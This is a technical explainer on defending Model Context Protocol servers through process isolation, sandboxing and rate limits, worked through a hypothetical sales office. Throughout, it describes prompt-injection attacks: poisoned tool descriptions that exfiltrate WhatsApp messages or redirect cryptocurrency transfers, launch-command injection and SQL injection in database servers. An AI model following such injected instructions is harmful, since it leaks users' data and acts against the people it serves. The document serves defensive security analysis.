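# Process isolation and rate limiting for connected MCP servers

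## How MCP servers are connected and how one can endanger another

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to call external tools and read external data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A developer who wants an assistant to search a database or send email writes or downloads a program called an MCP server, which any application that supports the protocol can then use. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' July 2026 announcement of the current version of the specification, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits.

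Much of the appeal and much of the danger of MCP come from connecting many servers at once. The servers have different authors and hold different secrets, but they all send their output to the same model, so an attacker who gains control of one may be able to do harm through the others. Two defences from ordinary computing seem natural here. The first is to run each server as its own process, so that no server can read another's memory. The second is to limit how often anyone can call each server and raise an alarm on sudden bursts. How much either defence helps depends on how the servers and the model are connected.

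In a hypothetical sales office, the assistant connects to three servers. One queries the customer database, one fetches web pages, and one sends email from the office's account. An attacker controls the web-fetching server, perhaps because its author was malicious from the start or because someone slipped bad code into an update. The database and email servers work as their authors intended.

### One tool call from request to result

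The host is the application the salesperson types into. It runs the model, stores the conversation and connects to the servers. For each server, the host creates a client, which is a connector that communicates only with that server. The office's assistant therefore has three clients, and no two servers are directly linked. The context window is the text the model reads at one time.

The context window starts to fill before the salesperson types anything. Each client requests a list of tools from its server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. According to the official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), the host then combines the tools from all the servers into a single registry that the model can read. A host with very many servers can load the descriptions gradually instead. The model may therefore already be reading text from all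 three servers, including text written by whoever now controls the web-fetching one.

Now the salesperson types: find our contact at Harlow Ltd, check their website for the new office address, and email them the renewal offer.

1. The host adds the request to the context window.
2. The model reads the request alongside the tool descriptions and writes out a tool call, naming the database server's lookup tool and giving "Harlow Ltd" as the argument.
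3. The host intercepts the call, works out which server offers that tool, and passes the call to the right client.
4. The client sends the server a message in JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for requests and replies. The message contains the tool's name, the arguments and some metadata, such as the protocol version. The conversation stays behind.
5. The database server runs the query and returns the contact's record.
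6. The host adds the record to the conversation, where the model reads it and decides what to do next.

The same loop runs again for the web page and then again for the email. By the end, the context window holds a customer record, a web page and a delivery confirmation. The database and email servers never received the page, but it was in the model's context when the model generated the email's recipient and wording.

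### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the same machine as the host. Under the Model Context Protocol's stdio transport, the client launches the server as a child process. The two exchange messages, one per line, over the server's standard input and standard output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. To stop the server, the client closes the server's input, waits, and kills the process if it does not exit. If the server crashes, the client should restart it.

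A stdio server is therefore a separate process with its own memory even before anyone adds a security measure, but it usually shares nearly everything else with the other servers. Unless someone restricts it, it runs with the rights of the user who started the host, so it can open that user's files and connect to any network the machine can reach.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP. Under the transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client sends each message as an HTTP POST to a single address, and the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream. Clients commonly authenticate with an access token. A remote server typically handles many clients, while a local one typically handles one.

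Suppose the web-fetching server and the database server both run on the salesperson's laptop, and the email server is remote. The office's owner can isolate the local servers but cannot control how processes are isolated on someone else's machines. A remote server has no direct access to the salesperson's files, but an attacker who takes one over may reach every customer who connects to it.

### What the "see into" principle covers

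The architecture section of the Model Context Protocol specification includes the design principle that servers should not be able to "read the whole conversation, nor 'see into' other servers". Each server should get only the information it needs, and the full conversation history should stay with the host.

The host does nearly all of the enforcement. It decides which clients may connect, applies security policy, gathers the context from all the clients and controls any interaction between servers. The specification overview of the Model Context Protocol also requires a host to get the user's explicit agreement before exposing user data to a server, and again before invoking any tool. Implementers should treat a server's descriptions of its tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

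But the maintainers state in the same document that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They also let each application decide how to use its model and manage the context. A careless host could copy the entire conversation into the arguments of every tool call, and its messages would still be valid MCP if the tool accepted that much text.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), its guidance for organisations that adopt the protocol, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that servers with no direct connection to each other can still be exposed to information that the client shares freely.

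The principle restricts what a server can read but puts no comparable restriction on what its output can cause, so even a careful host is still at risk. The web-fetching server cannot read the Harlow record, but its output sits in the same context window as the record, and the model reads both before writing the next call.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Older descriptions of MCP refer to sessions. A client and a server used to start with a handshake, and a remote server could then issue a session identifier that the client attached to every later request. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the session identifier, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

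A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an explicit handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. In their post on the release candidate of the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers argued that a model can reason about handles and combine them across tools in ways that hidden session state never allowed. But the handles also pass through the context window, where text from a compromised server may be present. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* tell servers never to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and to tie each handle to the logged-in user. That should stop a stranger who has stolen a handle. It protects much less against a call that the user's own assistant makes after reading a planted instruction, since that call carries the right user's credentials.

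The revision also deprecated sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text from the server's own prompt. One setting for these requests could be set to "allServers", which asked for context from every connected server. New software should not adopt sampling, but the feature will keep working for at least twelve months, so hosts that support it may remain in use well into 2027. In the meantime, a server can request sampling only in its reply to a client's request.

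Akamai, a network and security company, concluded that the revision fundamentally changes who is responsible for security. SecurityWeek reported that server developers and platform operators increasingly make decisions that the protocol used to enforce.

### Three routes from one server to the others

One server can endanger another through the machine they share. Ordinary process separation keeps the web-fetching server out of the database server's memory, but it doesn't by itself protect files. If the database password is in a configuration file in the salesperson's home directory, code inside the web-fetching server can read it and send it to the attacker without another MCP message. The attacker can then log in to the database directly.

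Access tokens can spread the damage in much the same way. If several services accept a token without checking which service it was issued for, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token on the others. The best-practice document therefore forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not explicitly issued for them.

Even a remote server can reach inside the client's network. When a client looks up how to log in to a server, it follows web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply an internal address, such as the one from which cloud machines fetch their own credentials. If the client follows it without checking, the request comes from inside the network, and an error message may leak details of the response to the attacker. Isolating the server process would not stop this, because the client makes the request.

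One server can endanger another through messages the model reads, even if the attacker has no access to the machine. Suppose the web-fetching server returns Harlow's page with a few added sentences that tell the assistant to look up the office's other customers and email their details to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text placed in data as an instruction. If the model follows these instructions, the database and email servers each receive a well-formed request from their own client and carry it out correctly.

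The NSA guidance describes a demonstration of this kind, in which researchers connected a client to a malicious server and to a trusted server for WhatsApp, the messaging service. Instructions in the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. To hide the attack, the malicious server provided a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to the hostile one after its second use. The demonstration shows that this attack is possible, but not how often a current model would follow such instructions.

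Conventional software has no close parallel, because a programmer decides in advance which component calls which. In MCP, control flow depends on "semantic context rather than code", according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the protocol's security. Tool names can also cause trouble, because a name has to be unique only within its own server. The NSA guidance cites research in which clients had no strict way to tell similarly named tools apart, so an outside server's tool could displace a legitimate one. In the sales office, for example, the web-fetching server might offer a second "customer lookup" tool.

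An attacker can use the message route without compromising a server, because an uncompromised web-fetching server that returns a hostile page delivers the same sentences to the model. Taking over the server also gives the attacker the machine route and the ability to alter every page and every tool description.

**An attacker can do harm through the number of calls alone.** Suppose the office has 4,000 customers and the lookup tool returns one record at a time. A salesperson might make fifty lookups in a day, while an attacker who wants to copy the whole customer list needs 4,000. That many calls could also slow the database server until nobody else in the office can use it. Similarly, sending too many emails could get the office's email account blocked.

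The web-fetching server cannot send these calls itself through MCP, which carries requests only from clients to servers. It has to get the model to make them, one after another, or steal a password and bypass the protocol. Sending many calls is therefore mostly a way for an attacker to gain more from the other two routes.

However, it can do harm on its own. The NSA guidance warns of "prompt storms" and of tasks that keep generating further tasks until a server stops responding. It also describes attackers who exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex requests. Operators can find these attacks hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use, and a simple count of calls would not necessarily catch them.

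### Preventing a compromise and containing one

Preventive measures are meant to stop a hostile server from being connected. The NSA guidance advises organisations to prefer servers that are still maintained and to put the servers' code through their strictest review. Asking the user's permission before a new local server runs serves the same purpose.

These checks are worth making, but a server can change what it does after the user has approved it, often without a new request for approval, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed. The protocol also supports changing tool lists during a conversation. The server notifies the client, and the host fetches the new list and updates the tools the model can use.

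Containment is meant to limit the damage after prevention has failed. In the sales office, that means the web-fetching server is hostile and connected, and nobody knows yet. Process isolation and rate limits are containment measures because neither makes an attacker less likely to take over the server. Some measures can serve either purpose. For example, a permission prompt at installation is prevention, and a prompt before each outgoing email is mostly containment. We can judge containment in the sales office by how many customer records get out, how many emails are sent in the office's name, and how long it takes someone to disconnect the server.

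## The case for running each server in its own process

Process isolation works even when the model is deceived. Suppose the hostile web-fetching server returns a page with instructions, supposedly from the office's IT department, to hand over everything in the database server's memory. Even if the model treats the instructions as genuine, the web-fetching server cannot read that memory, because the operating system controls access to it and the model cannot change the rules.

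Most other defences against a hostile server depend on judging language correctly. A filter has to recognise the malicious sentence, or the salesperson has to read a permission prompt carefully, even when tired. The attacker can keep rewording the page until one of those judgements is wrong. But rewording can't break the memory boundary between processes. To cross it, the attacker needs a flaw in the operating system or the processor, which is usually much harder to find than persuasive wording.

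People who favour isolation argue that an attacker who takes over one server should get only what that server already had, and that the operating system can enforce this with little overhead. They can accept that servers will still influence each other through the model. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a sandbox for MCP servers, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. They wanted a policy that "cannot be circumvented through prompt manipulation alone".

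### How separate address spaces work

The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that allocates memory and controls the hardware. When the host launches the database server and the web-fetching server as separate processes, the kernel keeps their memory apart.

1. The kernel gives each process an address space, which is a range of numbered locations that the process can use as memory.
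2. These numbers are virtual. For each process, the kernel keeps a page table that maps blocks of virtual addresses to blocks of the machine's physical memory.
3. The database server stores the Harlow record at its address 5,000. The processor looks up that address in the database server's page table and writes the record to, say, physical block 812.
4. The web-fetching server reads its own address 5,000. The processor now uses the web-fetching server's page table, which leads to physical block 97. The number is the same but the memory is different.
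5. If the web-fetching server tries an address that its table does not map, the processor halts the instruction and passes control to the kernel, which normally kills the program.
6. Only the kernel can edit page tables. A process that wants anything from outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection, has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel checks before carrying it out.

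The processor checks every memory access. Running the servers in separate processes also lets the database server keep running if the web-fetching server crashes.

Running each server in its own process does not isolate the tools within a server from one another. If a developer wrote one large MCP server with database, web and email tools, all three would share a page table, and a flaw in the code that reads web pages could expose the database password directly.

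### What servers under one account still share

Most of what an attacker wants is outside a process's memory. A local server normally has the rights of the user who started the host, so the web-fetching server can open the salesperson's documents, browser data and saved keys. It may also be able to edit the host's configuration file, which lists the commands that start each server, and thereby choose what runs the next time the host opens.

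Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to pass in passwords and access keys. On Linux, a process can usually read the environment variables that other processes under the same account started with. This matters because Bühler and colleagues estimated that 79.6% of 296 popular MCP servers need to read environment variables. On some systems, a program can also attach to another of the same user's programs as a debugger and read its memory, which bypasses the page tables. Some Linux distributions restrict such attachment by default.

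The servers also share the laptop's network connection. The web-fetching server can send what it finds to any address. It can also contact services on the laptop or office network that accept local connections without a password.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that a malicious stdio server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the official SDKs' stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Whoever deploys the servers has to add the isolation.

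### Adding layers to the process boundary

The office's owner can add restrictions one at a time, starting with the cheapest.

Giving each server its own user account lets ordinary file permissions protect its secrets. For example, the database password can be stored in a file that only the database server's account can read. Separate accounts also normally stop one server from attaching to another as a debugger.

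Namespaces go further by giving a process a private list of files, processes and network connections and hiding everything else. A container is largely a bundle of namespaces. If the owner gives the web-fetching server's container only an empty folder for temporary files, a search for saved passwords from inside the container finds none.

A system-call filter limits which system calls a process can make to the kernel. Linux offers hundreds of them, but a web fetcher needs only some, and a flaw in any of the rest could let an attacker escape the container. Resource quotas cap memory, processor time and disk use.

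A network allow-list blocks every connection except those to named destinations. It prevents theft more directly than any other layer because it can stop stolen data from leaving. But it suits a web-fetching server worse than almost any other kind. A weather server needs one address, while the sales assistant has to read the website of any customer the salesperson mentions. The owner could allow only the domains in the customer database. A weaker option is to block the office's internal addresses and leave the public web open, though an attacker could then still send data out.

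A virtual machine gives the server a simulated computer with its own kernel. Containers share the laptop's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can break the isolation of all of them. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine.

| Layer | What it denies the web-fetching server | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The database server's memory, by ordinary reads | The user's files, other servers' environment variables, the network |
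| Separate user account | The database password file and the salesperson's private documents | Files that every account can read, the network |
| Namespaces | Sight of other servers' processes and of any file the owner has not shared | Shared folders, flaws in the common kernel |
| System-call filter | Kernel functions that fetching pages does not require | Misuse of the functions it does require |
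| Resource quotas | Enough memory, disk or processor time to freeze the laptop | Theft that uses few resources |
| Network allow-list | Connections to the attacker's machine and to internal addresses | Data sent to a permitted site |
| Virtual machine | Direct attacks on the laptop's kernel | Flaws in the virtual machine software, anything shared with the laptop |

A hostile page passes through every layer in the table, because delivering pages is what the web-fetching server is for.

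### From Lampson to IsolateGPT

The problem is much older than AI assistants. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that the program could leak data through files, messages or the bill for its services, or by varying its use of the machine in ways another program can observe. A program that can't call any other program is easy to confine but of limited use. Lampson argued that if a confined program calls an untrusted one, the untrusted one must be confined too.

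That last rule is hard to apply to MCP because confining the database server does not confine the records it returns. The server passes the Harlow record to the model, which can then send it to the email server.

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, shows how well separation can work when the parts need to exchange little information. It once handled strangers' network traffic in a process with full administrator rights. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), by Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman, describes how they split it into an unprivileged process that handles the traffic and a small privileged one that carries out a short list of actions on request. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can request the actions on that list.

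Similarly, web browsers first relied on internal rules to stop one site from reading another's data, and later put sites in separate processes, most prominently in Chrome's Site Isolation. This separation helped protect against attacks that exploit the processor to read other data in the same process.

In OpenSSH and Chrome, programmers decided in advance which messages may pass between processes. But the messages between an AI model and its tools are mostly free text. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tried to restore some of that control for assistants that use third-party apps, which play much the same role as MCP servers.

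In IsolateGPT, a central process called the hub receives the user's request and identifies the app needed to handle it. The hub starts a separate process, called a spoke, for that app. Each spoke has its own instance of the language model and its own record of past conversations. It also has a system-call filter and limits on processor time, memory and file size, and it can connect only to the app's own domain.

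Spokes cannot contact each other directly. If the email app needs a document from the cloud-drive app, its spoke requests that function from the hub and receives the required format for the request. Code that does not use a language model checks the format and relays the message. The user must approve the exchange, and the hub adds a warning if the request does not match its earlier plan for the task.

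The researchers compared this with a version that had the same features but ran everything together. Of 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to misuse one another or steal data, 20.2% succeeded without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, and every prompt carried a warning.

These two figures measure different things. The 7.6% is a maximum, reached only if users approve every request. If they refused every request, the figure would be zero. Wu and colleagues did not test how real users respond. They also ran the experiment on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 20.2% is weak evidence of how often the same attacks would succeed against a current model.

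In one IsolateGPT demonstration, two ride-hailing apps each quoted a fare, and the malicious one included an instruction to add $10 to its rival's price. In the shared system, the model followed the instruction. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only the model instance in the malicious app's own spoke, which never handled the rival's quote. Splitting the context window therefore stopped the attack. A typical MCP host keeps one model and one context window for all its servers, so running the servers in separate processes reproduces only part of IsolateGPT, and probably the less important part for this kind of attack.

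Splitting the model also caused most of the overhead. Wu and colleagues reported an overhead below 30% for about three-quarters of their test queries, but most of the rest involved several apps. Queries that used multiple apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, and queries in which apps had to collaborate took 49 seconds instead of 25. Those times exclude any delay from users granting permissions, because the system granted them automatically in the tests. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. The researchers said that their prototype was unoptimised and that the tests started every spoke from scratch, so a finished product could presumably do better.

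### What AgentBound measured

AgentBound sandboxes only the servers and does not change the model or the host's conversation, which makes it a cleaner test of what operating-system isolation contributes.

Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. Bühler and colleagues modelled the list on Android's app permissions. When the server starts, the user narrows each general permission to a specific one, such as a particular folder or website. AgentBound then launches the server in its own Docker container. The container holds only the approved folders and environment variables, and its firewall blocks any destination the user hasn't approved. The server's code needs no changes.

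Writing manifests for thousands of existing servers would be tedious, so the researchers had language models draft them from source code. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. Most never replied, but developers accepted 17 drafts (17.7%) as correct and rejected four. The reported accuracy of 80.9% seems to come from only those 21 verdicts. A separate check is more reassuring. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the automatic versions agreed on 787 of 816 individual permissions. Most of the disagreements were permissions that the draft had left out, which is the safer kind of error because it breaks a feature without giving an attacker anything.

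The researchers began their security tests with their own server, which tried to steal an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server stole the key. With network access blocked, it read the key but could not send it anywhere. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

They then tested AgentBound on fourteen malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight of them, including two servers that secretly replaced the address they were supposed to contact with the attacker's, and one whose tool description became malicious after the user had come to trust it. Attacks on five servers got through, and the last server combined attacks that AgentBound stopped with attacks that it didn't.

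Bühler and colleagues summarise this as preventing every attack that targeted system resources and violated the policy. That is close to saying that the sandbox enforces its policy, which is worth confirming. But it doesn't show how many real attacks would violate a policy, and fourteen servers from test collections are not enough to find out.

In one failure, a server that only told the time had a tool description instructing the model to send the money to a certain "privacy proxy" whenever it used another server's tool to transfer cryptocurrency. The time server accessed no files and opened no forbidden connections, and the wallet server made the kind of transfer it was built to make. Both stayed within their manifests, but the money still went to the wrong place.

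A sandbox can sometimes interrupt an attack that travels through the model, though. The researchers describe a poisoned tool description with instructions for the model to erase every file it reads and post the contents to an outside website. If the file server has read-only access and the web server can contact only one documentation site, both steps fail even when the model follows the instructions. Narrow permissions on the legitimate servers therefore matter as well as a strict sandbox around the hostile one. This helps less in the sales office, because the email server must be able to send messages to outsiders.

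The sandbox added little delay. It lengthened each server's start-up by 89 to 321 milliseconds on a Mac laptop and 181 to 433 milliseconds on a Linux virtual machine, excluding package downloads and installation. These figures come from subtracting the researchers' start-up times without the sandbox from those with it. After start-up, the sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on the Mac and 0.29 on Linux. The salesperson would not notice this, because a model takes far longer to write a tool call.

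AgentBound has some gaps. It installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so a malicious installation script would run with unrestricted access. It also resolves permitted domain names to IP addresses at startup, and because many unrelated websites can share one address, permitting one site can permit others. Because AgentBound relies on Docker and the shared Linux kernel, a flaw in either could let a server escape its container.

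### When the launch command is the attack

Isolation between running processes doesn't help if the attacker chooses which program to run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* raised this objection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates the report to 15 April 2026.

To start a local server, the host passes a command to MCP's official software kit, which runs it. OX Security found that the kit would run any command. If the command did not start a working MCP server, the kit returned an error, but only after the command had run. An application that let outsiders fill in the launch command therefore let them run any command on its machine. The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a tool that let developers configure their own servers, and traced it through LangChain, a popular framework for building AI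 applications, to the official kits. They say they ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and they estimate that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. OX Security sells protection against this flaw.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that LangChain and Anthropic both told OX Security that this was "expected behavior". Anthropic added that the issue was not a valid vulnerability, because the file change requires the user's explicit permission. Infosecurity Magazine, citing OX Security, reports that Anthropic also considers the way stdio launches programs a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input.

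The reply about a file change seems to address only attacks that alter the host's configuration file. It doesn't apply to a hosted platform where a stranger supplies the command over the web. The reply may not always hold for configuration files either. OX Security reported that in Windsurf, a programming editor, a hostile web page led the assistant to add a server entry without showing the user the change, and that the new entry's command then ran without further action by the user. OX Security said Windsurf was the only editor it studied in which the attack needed no user interaction.

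Anthropic is right about the mechanism. This transport exists to launch programs, and a host can't tell whether a program will behave as an MCP server without running it. It is therefore less damning than it sounds that the command ran despite the error. The complaint about defaults is stronger. OX Security asked for the kits either to accept only commands from a list the developer had set in advance or to require developers to turn on a setting that names the danger. Either change would have made a careless design harder to write.

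A list of permitted commands is only a partial fix. Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, already had one, and the researchers got around it by passing an unexpected argument to a permitted command.

Advocates of process isolation would conclude that the host should start every command inside the sandbox. A malicious command launched in a restricted container can reach only the container's one empty folder and its short list of network destinations. If the host restricts the command only after running it, the attacker has already had access to the whole account. OX Security itself recommends running MCP services in a sandbox, among other measures.

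### Caches that reconnect separate tenants

Separate processes can still exchange data through anything they both read and write. Shared caches are easy to overlook because they exist only to save time.

Suppose the office replaces its web-fetching server with a remote one that an honest operator runs for hundreds of companies. The operator gives each company its own process, but all the processes share one cache of recently fetched pages, filed by web address. An attacker signs up as a customer and finds a way to store a doctored copy of Harlow's page under Harlow's address. When the sales office next asks for that page, its own isolated process returns the attacker's version. The doctored copy stays in the cache even if the operator restarts every process.

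The same arrangement can also leak data between companies. If a server caches the results of customer lookups by search term alone, two companies that search for "Harlow" may see each other's records.

On a laptop, the equivalent is a folder of software packages that several servers load and can write to. The web-fetching server could alter a package, and the database server would run the altered code with its own password the next time it started. Sharing the folder as read-only would prevent this. In the remote case, the operator can file each entry under both the company's identity and the address, but the server would then have to fetch popular pages many times.

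These examples follow from how caches work, and neither is a recorded attack on an MCP server. Other failures between tenants are better documented. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management company, that exposed customers' data to other customers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, includes hosts that share a context window between different users' sessions. Isolating the server processes would not fix that, because the mixing happens inside the host.

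### Harm from inside the sandbox

A sandbox has to allow the access a server needs to do its job, and some of that access is dangerous. The sales office's database server, for example, needs a connection to the customer database. If the office gave it an account that can read, change and delete every record, an attacker who controls its queries can do the same through the permitted connection.

Researchers at Akamai used an automated, AI-supported tool to look for this sort of weakness in about 300 official MCP servers, focusing on how the servers dealt with the systems behind them. Between September and November 2025, they reported flaws in three database servers to the organisations responsible.

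The server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, checked the queries it received but not the database name sent with them. An attacker could write extra commands into the name (SQL injection), and the server would place them at the start of the query. The server then checked only the first part of the combined query. Anyone with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the database. Because the model fills in the database name, an instruction planted in its input might be enough to cause the same attack.

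In HTTP mode, the server for Apache Pinot, another analytical database, accepted connections on all of the machine's network interfaces and required no login. It checked only that each query began with "SELECT", which in principle restricts a user to reading data. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Alibaba's database server similarly let anyone who could reach it search descriptions of the stored tables.

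Process isolation would not have stopped an attack on the Doris flaw. The attack uses the server's connection to its database, and the server is useless without that connection. Akamai did not test any sandboxes, but Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on one server with an SQL injection flaw, and AgentBound failed to stop the attack for the same reason.

The Pinot and Alibaba cases support isolation more strongly. In both, the attacker had to reach the server over the network, and a container that accepts connections only from the host would have blocked outsiders. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists network binding and isolation failures as a separate threat category from failures in how designers assign privileges. A sandbox can correct the first kind of failure but does little about the second.

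A server can do harm over a permitted connection even when its code has no flaws. Errico and colleagues, who work at companies that sell security and MCP products, describe an unofficial server for Postmark, an email-sending service, that silently added the attackers as hidden recipients of every message. An allow-list would presumably have permitted this, because the copies went out through the same email service as the real messages.

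Shen and colleagues also argue that network isolation offers limited protection once one agent can talk to many servers, because the agent connects the networks. They give an example from 2025, in which attackers put malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. An assistant read one of the files and then used a second tool to send out data from private repositories. They say sandboxing did not stop the attack because the assistant had the necessary privileges and took the actions itself.

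Overly broad database rights are mostly a problem to fix in the database. Akamai recommends giving servers only the back-end access they need and checking every argument on the server side. The sales office could give the assistant an account that can only read contact details, one customer at a time. An attacker would then be unable to delete records, however they phrased the request, but could still copy them through repeated lookups, because a container's limits on memory and processor time don't cap the number of customers a server can look up.

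## The case for a rate limit on each server

A rate limit can cap those lookups. A small program called a limiter counts calls to the database server and refuses any that exceed an allowance. It doesn't examine the contents of a call, so it treats the attacker's lookups and the salesperson's the same.

The main argument for rate limits is that they work even if nobody recognises the attack or works out which server is hostile. If an attack on the sales office gets past every filter and the sandbox, and the model starts looking up customers for the attacker, a limiter that accepts ten lookups a minute still restricts the attacker to ten a minute.

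*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), which discusses AI agents that delegate work to each other, also assumes that an attacker will eventually take over some component, and that designers should therefore limit in advance how much damage it can do. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to an application's tools, requires rate limits partly so that someone with a stolen key cannot copy out data quickly. A limit also helps when no attacker is involved, because a model that receives an ambiguous error can overload a database by repeating the same call two hundred times.

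In the sales office, the limits on the honest servers matter most, because the hostile web-fetching server does its damage by getting the model to call them. A limit on the web-fetching server would reduce how often the attacker can send text to the model, but one page may be enough to get the model to make those calls.

### Three ways of counting calls

The simplest limiter uses a fixed window. If the limit is ten calls per minute, for example, it counts the calls it accepts in each clock minute, refuses more once the count reaches ten, and resets the count when the next minute begins. An attacker can make ten calls at the end of one minute and ten more at the start of the next, getting twice the limit through in about a second.

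A sliding window removes this loophole. The limiter stores the time of every call it accepts. When a new call arrives, it deletes the times that are more than a minute old and accepts the call only if fewer than ten remain, so no sixty-second stretch can contain more than ten accepted calls. A sliding window uses more memory than a fixed one, but the difference would be negligible for an office with three servers. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, calculates that a sliding window with a limit of 100 calls needs 800 megabytes for a million users, compared with 16 megabytes for fixed windows.

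Developers do confuse fixed and sliding windows. Zhu and colleagues call OpenPort's example rule a fixed window, but their formula counts the calls accepted in the period just before each request, which makes it a sliding window. A developer who goes by the name and builds a fixed window will reintroduce the loophole.

A token bucket limits short bursts and sustained use separately. The bucket holds at most B tokens, which are units of allowance unrelated to access tokens. Each accepted call removes one token, and the limiter refuses calls when the bucket is empty. It adds r tokens per unit of time, up to the maximum of B. With B = 10 and r = 10 a minute, the assistant can make ten lookups at once after a quiet spell and then one every six seconds. This suits AI assistants, which often make several calls in quick succession and then wait while a person reads the answer. According to *Beyond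 Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies apply to models in use, Anthropic limits access to its models with token buckets.

The table gives the largest number of calls that each method can accept in an interval when its limit is ten a minute.

| Method | In one second | In one minute | In thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 20 | 20 | 310 |
| Sliding window | 10 | 10 | 300 |
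| Token bucket with B = 10 | 10 | 20 | 310 |

Guan prefers the sliding window because a fixed window can let through twice the limit. The token bucket isn't much better, since it also accepts up to twenty calls in a minute, but the owner can change the burst without changing the rate. With B = 3, at most thirteen calls can pass in a minute. Over half an hour, the three methods barely differ, so the choice of method matters much less for data theft than the values the owner sets.

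A limiter can also cap the number of calls in progress at once. This protects better against the legitimate but overly complex requests that the NSA guidance warned about, because ten heavy queries running together can freeze a database that would handle a hundred light ones.

### The most that an attacker can take

The token bucket gives a simple upper limit on damage. Take any interval of length T. The bucket holds at most B tokens at the start, and the limiter adds at most rT more before the end. Every accepted call removes one token, and the bucket can never hold fewer than zero. The number of accepted calls, N, therefore satisfies

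N ≤ B + rT.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, shows the same result on a graph of total traffic against time. One straight line climbs at the rate r, and a second runs parallel to it, B higher. Traffic limited by the bucket can never rise above the second line. An attacker can reach that line by waiting for a full bucket, emptying it at once, and then spending each new token as it arrives.

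If each call returns at most v records, then at most v(B + rT) records leave in the interval.

So far the lookup tool has returned one record at a time. Suppose the developer adds a search that returns up to fifty records per call. The office sets B = 10 and r = 10 a minute, and an attack runs for thirty minutes before someone disconnects the servers. At most 10 + 10 × 30 = 310 calls pass, so at most 50 × 310 = 15,500 records leave.

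The office has only 4,000 customers. If each call returns fifty records, the attacker can copy the whole list in eighty calls, which takes seven minutes, so the limit achieves almost nothing. The same limiter holds the half-hour loss to 310 customers, under 8% of the list, if each call returns one record, and copying the whole list would then take more than six and a half hours. An owner can't tell how much a limit protects without checking how much each call returns.

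The bound also holds only if every call passes through the limiter. An attacker who logs in to the database directly with a stolen password bypasses the limiter.

v also has to be a true maximum. With a flaw like the one Akamai found in the Apache Doris server, a single accepted call could in principle take or destroy everything the server's account can reach. The validity of the arithmetic therefore depends partly on careful checking of arguments.

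### Choosing B and r

A limit of ten lookups a minute allows about 4,800 in an eight-hour day, while the salesperson makes around fifty, so the limit is much looser than it looks. Much of the damage that a limit permits comes from guessing r when the owner could have checked a log.

For any chosen r, a log of normal use gives the smallest B that would have refused no calls. The excess for any stretch of the log is the number of calls in it minus r times its length, and the B required is the largest excess. If the office picks r = 20 an hour, the busiest hour in the log, with 26 lookups, has an excess of 6. The busiest three minutes contain 9 lookups, and the limiter would have added 1 in that time, so the excess is 8. If no other stretch has a larger excess, a bucket of 8 would have accepted every call in the log, and a bucket of 10 leaves room for slightly larger bursts.

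With those settings, an attacker can make at most 20 calls in half an hour instead of 310. Even if every call is a fifty-record search, the attacker gets at most 1,000 records. The salesperson would not have noticed a difference on any day in the log.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set allowances in a similar way, although they limit the text an agent's model processes rather than its tool calls. They measure demand on harmless runs and then keep that figure fixed. The office needs to collect its log while no hostile server is active, because otherwise the attacker's calls would be counted as normal use.

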